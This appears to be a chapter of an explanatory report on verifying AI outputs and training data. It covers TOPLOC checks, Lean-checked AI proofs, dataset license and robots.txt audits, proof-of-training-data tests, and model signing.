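The network that trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model from 2025, checked its contributors' work instead of asking for opinions. Strangers ran the model on their own computers to generate training text, and sent TOPLOC fingerprints of the computation with their results. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), validators could check a batch up to 100 times faster than a contributor had produced it. They also checked how the model's words had been selected, which the fingerprints alone don't cover.

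The network can reduce the work further by checking a random sample. Suppose a provider saves $1 for each batch it cheats on, validators check one batch in ten, and the provider is fined $20 for each failed check. A provider that cheats on ten batches saves $10 but pays an average of $20 in penalties. Validators gain nothing by guessing each other's answers, because each can compare the fingerprint with the model's actual activations.

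But INTELLECT-2's checks only show whether a provider ran the right model, while Bittensor's validators are supposed to judge whether the work is good. Judging quality is harder, and the quality of something like a translation can't be checked by comparing fingerprints, so INTELLECT-2's method can't simply replace Bittensor's scoring.

### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the third claim directly, and then the second no longer matters. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Yang (杨, 2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day, and that OpenAI put both the original proof and the Lean version on GitHub.

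Anyone can download the Lean version and run it. The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the axioms of mathematics or from earlier steps. It uses exact logical rules, so rounding isn't a problem and the result is the same on any chip. A reader doesn't need to know which model wrote the proof or whether OpenAI is trustworthy. Checking the proof doesn't require a vote, and a blockchain could only add a record of its date.

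OpenAI also announced that its models had produced a mathematical proof about the forces inside atomic nuclei, but this result lacked this advantage. Yang reports that experts, including a Nobel Prize winner in physics, were reviewing it, while the two results in mathematics and computer science had Lean proofs.

### Does the formal statement match the question?

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. For the counting numbers, for example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. A mathematician would expect (2 − 3) + 3 to be 2, but in Lean it is 3. A formula that is true on paper can therefore be false in Lean if the person who translated it forgot this rule. Dalal used Lean to check some new cryptography in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* and considers human review necessary for the same reason.

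Checking takes work when there are many results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide to part of the collection, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs by then.

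A Lean proof may also cover only some of a paper's claims. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. That Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

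Some mathematical statements are easy to compare with their formal versions. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2, and a student could compare that with a one-line Lean statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof that took 11 days to produce. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said it used "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The local smoothing conjecture needs many more definitions, and somebody has to read each one.

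FlashProve has a similar gap. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is secure, but they only tested the programs that carry it out, so a bug in those programs could still let a false proof through.

### Other outputs with a checker

A few other kinds of AI output are easy to check by program. Many more have parts that a program can check:

| Output | What a program can check | What people have to judge |
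|---|---|---|
| Factors of a large number | Whether they multiply to give the number | Very little |
| A mathematical proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Software | Whether it passes tests or meets a formal specification | Whether the tests or specification cover what users need |
| A summary of the dam log | Whether the quoted lines are in the log | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
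| An opinion on who was to blame for the flood | Whether the cited documents exist | Almost everything else |

Asking several language models and taking the majority answer doesn't remove the need for judgment, because they often make the same mistakes.

The agency in Porto could ask the model to quote the log line that records the warning. Software can instantly confirm that the line is in the log, and an editor can read it in a few seconds. The quote would be better evidence that the reply is correct than a proof that the right model produced it. The editor would still have to check whether the company's log is accurate, perhaps by asking people near the dam if they got the message.

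## Proving what data a model was trained on

A reader can check a quoted line from the dam log without knowing anything about the model that found it. The model's replies reveal much less about its training data. Suppose the agency in Porto licenses its archive of 200,000 articles to a developer. The developer promises to train a Portuguese language model on the archive and on parliamentary records, and on nothing else. The agency, the model's customers or a rival newspaper might want proof of three claims:

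- The archive comes from the agency, and its license allows training.
- The developer trained the model on the archive.
- The developer used no other data.

The last claim is the hardest to prove. The developer could hash every document, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish the root. The agency could then check that its flood report is in the tree. If the developer sorts the hashes first, the rival can also get proof that one of its articles is not in the tree, by seeing two adjacent hashes between which the article's hash would fall. But the tree contains only what the developer put there, so it can't show whether the developer left out some of the training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could easily cheat by training on privately scraped data first and on the declared data afterward.

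### Licenses that got lost

Even the first claim often lacks good records. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, traces public datasets back to their creators. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). They looked for the license each creator had chosen and compared it with the one listed on three popular websites.

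| Website | No license listed | Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 7 of 432 |

The team searched papers and repositories and reduced the share of datasets without a license to about 31%. Many labels were wrong because contributors had given the license for a project's code instead of the license for its data. The paper also reports that the sites were too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, but these figures include restricted datasets for which a site listed no license. The last column of the table counts only datasets that a site wrongly listed as open to commercial use.

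A correct license can still conflict with the terms of the dataset's sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited 3,916 datasets. By volume, 21% of the text had a non-commercial license, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. For speech the figures were 26% and 78%, and for video 33% and 99%. The text restrictions often came from companies such as OpenAI, whose models had generated some of the examples and whose terms forbid using the output to build competing models. It is disputed whether such terms bind people who didn't generate the text themselves, and a whole dataset seems to be counted as restricted if any one of its sources is. Still, a signature on the dataset's license would not resolve the conflict.

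### Permissions that changed after the crawl

Most of the text that language models are first trained on comes from web pages, whose owners state their wishes in the site's terms of service and in robots.txt, a file that lists where crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not go. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training collections in *Consent in Crisis*.

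Among the largest sources, the share of text from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from under 3% in April 2023 to between 20% and 33% a year later, depending on the collection. Across the full collections, it rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. The increase was greatest among large news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. Sites' terms of service and robots.txt files also often conflicted. In C4, one of the three collections, terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text, but robots.txt blocked far less.

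Websites also set different rules for different AI companies' crawlers. Among the largest sources in the C4 dataset, sites supplying 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites supplying only 4.1% blocked Meta's.

C4 contains pages from April 2019, four years before most of the robots.txt blocks on AI crawlers. A developer that wants to prove it followed a site's wishes therefore has to show when it fetched the page and what the site's robots.txt contained that day. Longpre and colleagues reconstructed the history of these files from the Internet Archive's copies, which have gaps. A developer could avoid such gaps by saving each site's robots.txt along with its pages and timestamping both.

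The initiative's more recent work suggests that outsiders have less to audit than before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This share counts downloads rather than models, so a few popular models with secret data may account for part of the fall. It also leaves out models that companies offer only as a paid service, most of which disclose even less.

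### Proof-of-learning and how to fake it

Even if a developer discloses its data, an auditor still needs evidence that the data produced the model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. The auditor picks a few checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

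Researchers soon found ways to fake such a history with little computation. An attacker who has copied a finished model can pass off weights close to the finished ones as a random starting point, which leaves very little training to fake. The attacker can also design training examples that push the weights in whatever direction the false history requires. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites research that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in proof-of-learning and concluded that fixing them would require a better understanding of how training works.

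Proof-of-learning also had an easier goal. It was meant to stop people who wanted to fake a proof for less than the cost of real training, such as someone claiming to have trained a model they stole. A developer hiding illegal training data might be willing to spend more than that.

### Proof-of-training-data, step by step

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a stricter version:

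1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed.
2. A public program turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in that order stay out of training, for use as a comparison.
3. The developer trains the model in that order and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
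4. It gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The auditor recomputes the seed, confirms the starting weights and runs quick tests on every segment.
6. The auditor repeats the training for suspicious segments and a few random ones.

The seed prevents the developer from training first and later looking for an innocent dataset to report. If the developer changes one comma in one article, the seed changes, and so does the order of all the other articles. The saved checkpoints would then no longer match the new order. The developer also can't design an article to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on that article.

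The quick tests rely on a habit of language models. Right after training on a text, they predict it unusually well, and then the advantage fades. Prediction error is called loss, and the test computes

memorization = average loss on the comparison texts − loss on the training text.

The table gives invented figures for the texts in segment 7.

| | Before segment 7 | Right after it | After segment 8 |
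|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on comparison texts | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3.16 |
| Loss on segment 7 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| Memorization | 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If the model's memorization of the texts doesn't peak right after segment 7, the developer probably didn't train on them at that point. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the texts.

A related test puts an upper limit on the share of texts the developer skipped. The auditor finds the level of memorization gain that 10% of the comparison texts fall below. Suppose that only 1% of the training texts fall below it when the developer uses all of them. If the developer skips half, the figure rises to 5.5%, because the skipped texts behave like comparison texts. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, so the developer skipped at most 55%. The auditor has to repeat the segment to confirm that any texts were skipped.

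Repeating a training segment never gives exactly the same weights, because of rounding. The auditor therefore divides the distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If the weights moved 10 units both times and ended up 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is within the range that honest repeats produce.

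### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens, or word fragments, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also confirmed the memorization effect on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and found it clearer in the larger ones.

| Attack | What gave it away |
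|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier texts |
| Inventing checkpoints by averaging two real ones | No peak in memorization |
| Skipping part of the declared data | Too many texts with low memorization gain |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |

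The quick tests take 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting repeated segments. With 18 segments, repeating each one adds another 5.6%. The memorization tests can't find undeclared data because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test, so the auditor has to repeat at least some segments. If the developer added data to nine of the 18, repeating two at random would catch it about 76% of the time. If it added data to only one, the chance would be 11%, unless the addition was large enough to show up in the weights.

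That is a serious limit for the rival newspaper. A thousand of its articles might come to a million tokens, or 0.2% of one segment, while the smallest addition in the experiment was 5%, about 25 times as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a few texts planted to make the model misbehave. It works better for checking things such as whether a developer secretly used a large collection of computer code.

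A developer could also hide data inside the declared dataset. It could train a second model on the rival's articles, have that model write new ones, and declare only the new articles. Every hash and checkpoint would be correct. The auditor would have to ask where the new articles came from, which raises the same problem as the first claim.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Nobody can hash that data in advance, because the model produces it during training. This gap was modest in 2023, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. INTELLECT-2's fingerprints help show that the right model generated the data, but they don't show that the developer trained on all of it and nothing else.

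*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that the tests covered only one attack at a time. A developer might combine attacks, for example by skipping some declared texts and adding the same number of secret ones, so that the weights change by about the usual amount. The developer also has to show the auditor its data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

### Progress since 2023

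Verde's software, which makes different chips produce identical results, also works for training. An auditor who repeats a segment of training could therefore require an exact match instead of allowing for rounding differences. This would reveal even a small secret addition to the training data, but only in the segments the auditor repeats. Using the software slows training.

Zero-knowledge proofs could protect the developer's secrets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using them for fine-tuning and ties them to a record of the data's origin and permitted uses. It also discusses methods that certify a statistical property of the data, such as a minimum share of Portuguese texts, without revealing any of the texts.

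Fine-tuning is a sensible place to start with training proofs because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. If a proof costs 50 times as much as the training itself, roughly the ratio for proofs of a model's replies, proving a $1,000 fine-tuning job would cost $50,000. Proving a $10 million training run would cost $500 million, compared with about $130,000 for the quick memorization tests and $560,000 for each repeated segment. Statistical tests are therefore likely to remain the only affordable option for large models for some time. No leading developer appears to have let an outside auditor run such tests on a full training run.

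### Signed datasets and models

Signed records take less work because they show who made a statement without testing whether it is true. Several groups are trying to standardize what these records contain. CDP Institute's *New Data Provenance Standards Launched* reports that the Data & Trust Alliance, whose members include IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, published version 1.0.0 of a standard for describing where a dataset comes from. A committee at the standards body OASIS, backed by Microsoft and Red Hat, among others, is working on a cross-industry version. A shared format would help with the missing licenses if dataset creators fill it in and people who repackage the data keep that information.

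*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar record for the whole development process. It would list every source, filter and dataset version, as well as who approved any exception for a questionable source. The paper's example is OLMo, an open model whose developers already publish much of this information. As with a Merkle tree, a developer could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

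Model signing answers a different question, which is whether a downloaded model is the one the developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation published version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. It can use Sigstore, a free signing service, in the following way:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes.
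3. The tool signs the list, and Sigstore's transparency log records the signature.
4. A user who downloads the model hashes the files and checks the list, the signature and the log entry.

The developer can delete the key after signing, so nobody can steal it later. If someone breaks into the developer's account and signs a fake model, the signature appears in the public log, where the developer can notice it. As with website certificates, this works only if somebody monitors the log.

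A signature shows that nobody has replaced the model since the developer signed it, but not what data the model was trained on. The developer could also sign its list of training documents and refer to that list in the model's record. The agency could then quote the signed list in court if it turned out to be false.

### Opting out of training

A publisher can also attach to the file a statement that allows or forbids uses such as AI training. The Creator Assertions Working Group has written a training and data-mining statement of this kind for Content Credentials. The signature protects the statement from changes, but can't show whether a developer obeyed it. A stranger could also sign a copy of the Porto photo and give permission that only the agency has the right to give.

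The EU is deciding how much legal weight such statements should have. Its copyright law lets developers mine publicly available content unless the rights holder objects in a machine-readable way, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these objections. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and other suitable protocols (European Commission, 2026). The Commission wants to list generally agreed protocols and review the list at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

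Agreement on an opt-out standard has been hard to reach. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary the following week, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from a technology industry group's policy project, says that participants disagreed so much that the Commission delayed the second workshop. In July, IPTC said that the statement for Content Credentials was among the candidates and that it expected a final list late in the year. On 19 October, Creative Commons still complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was "no agreed standard" and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. The Commission doesn't appear to have published its list by early December.

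The industry article calls the Content Credentials statement unworkable because platforms strip metadata and because metadata can't reliably show who owns a work. The industry would benefit from fewer opt-outs, but both points are sound. Most of the news images in IPTC's crawl had no embedded metadata, so a training statement would seldom have survived. This is a reason to let publishers use other methods alongside the statement rather than instead of it, because robots.txt covers an agency's own website but not the copies of its photos on other sites.

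Most website owners have made no choice about AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. Only 1.3% opted out, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The earlier American figures are much higher because they measure the amount of text rather than the number of sites, and concentrate on the largest sources.

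Many opt-outs from AI training weren't the website owner's decision. In the Czech Republic, 78% came from the default settings of a web platform or hosting company, and in Slovakia 71% did. When a company blocked AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites had the block, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Lawenda calls this reliance on defaults "delegated consent". A signed and timestamped copy of such a setting would prove what the setting was, but not that the owner had thought about whether to allow AI training.

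### Story and Ocean

Story Protocol registers creative works on its own blockchain. A user submits a work's description and license terms, which can cover AI training, and the software issues a unique token for the work. Others can then buy a license or pay royalties through smart contracts. This could help a photographer sell many small licenses without negotiating each one.

Story doesn't require proof of ownership before registration, so a stranger could register the Porto photo first, much as Eden registered the Mona Lisa. The agency could put down a deposit and challenge the entry. Story has used UMA to decide such disputes, so the token holders who ruled on whether Zelensky wore a suit could also decide who took the photo.

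Ocean Protocol is a marketplace for datasets. The seller registers a dataset, keeps the files on a server and issues tokens that grant access to them. The blockchain records that a particular account bought access, but not what the buyer did with the files. It also can't show that the seller had the right to sell them.

Ocean also has a Compute-to-Data mode, which comes closer to documenting training. The buyer sends a program to the seller's server, which runs it on the data and returns only the result, such as a trained model. The server's records could show that this program used this dataset. But the buyer has to trust the server, and can still train the model on other data afterward.

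Both registries record offers and payments better than training. For example, a developer could pay for the Porto archive on Story and scrape the rival's articles the same day. There seems to be no well-documented case of an outsider using either registry to establish what a major AI model was trained on.

### Fixing a training history in time

A shared log is more useful for preventing a developer from replacing its training record later. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit points out that the developer has to commit to this record before knowing how the auditor will test it. Otherwise, the developer could wait until the tests are public and then prepare a record that passes them.

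Suppose the developer starts training in January 2027 and the rival newspaper sues in 2029. Without an early commitment, the developer has two years to invent a clean dataset and matching checkpoints. If it had put the seed in a public log before training and added the hash of each checkpoint during training, it would have to produce the files that match those hashes. Competitors would learn nothing about the data, because the log would hold only the seed and the hashes.

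The developer could still log two training histories and reveal the more convenient one. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to identify one logged history in each model's signature at release. The commitment also wouldn't reveal data that the developer had left out from the start, so the auditor would still have to repeat segments of the training to look for it.

A transparency log with several independent operators would be enough for most disputes between companies, and the developer could add a Bitcoin timestamp for almost nothing. A public blockchain matters more if the parties can't agree on any operator. Choi and colleagues mention countries that don't trust each other's claims about military AI. Two such countries might both accept a date from Bitcoin, but each would still have to let the other test its data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running these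 tests on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, which would be much harder to arrange than the timestamp.
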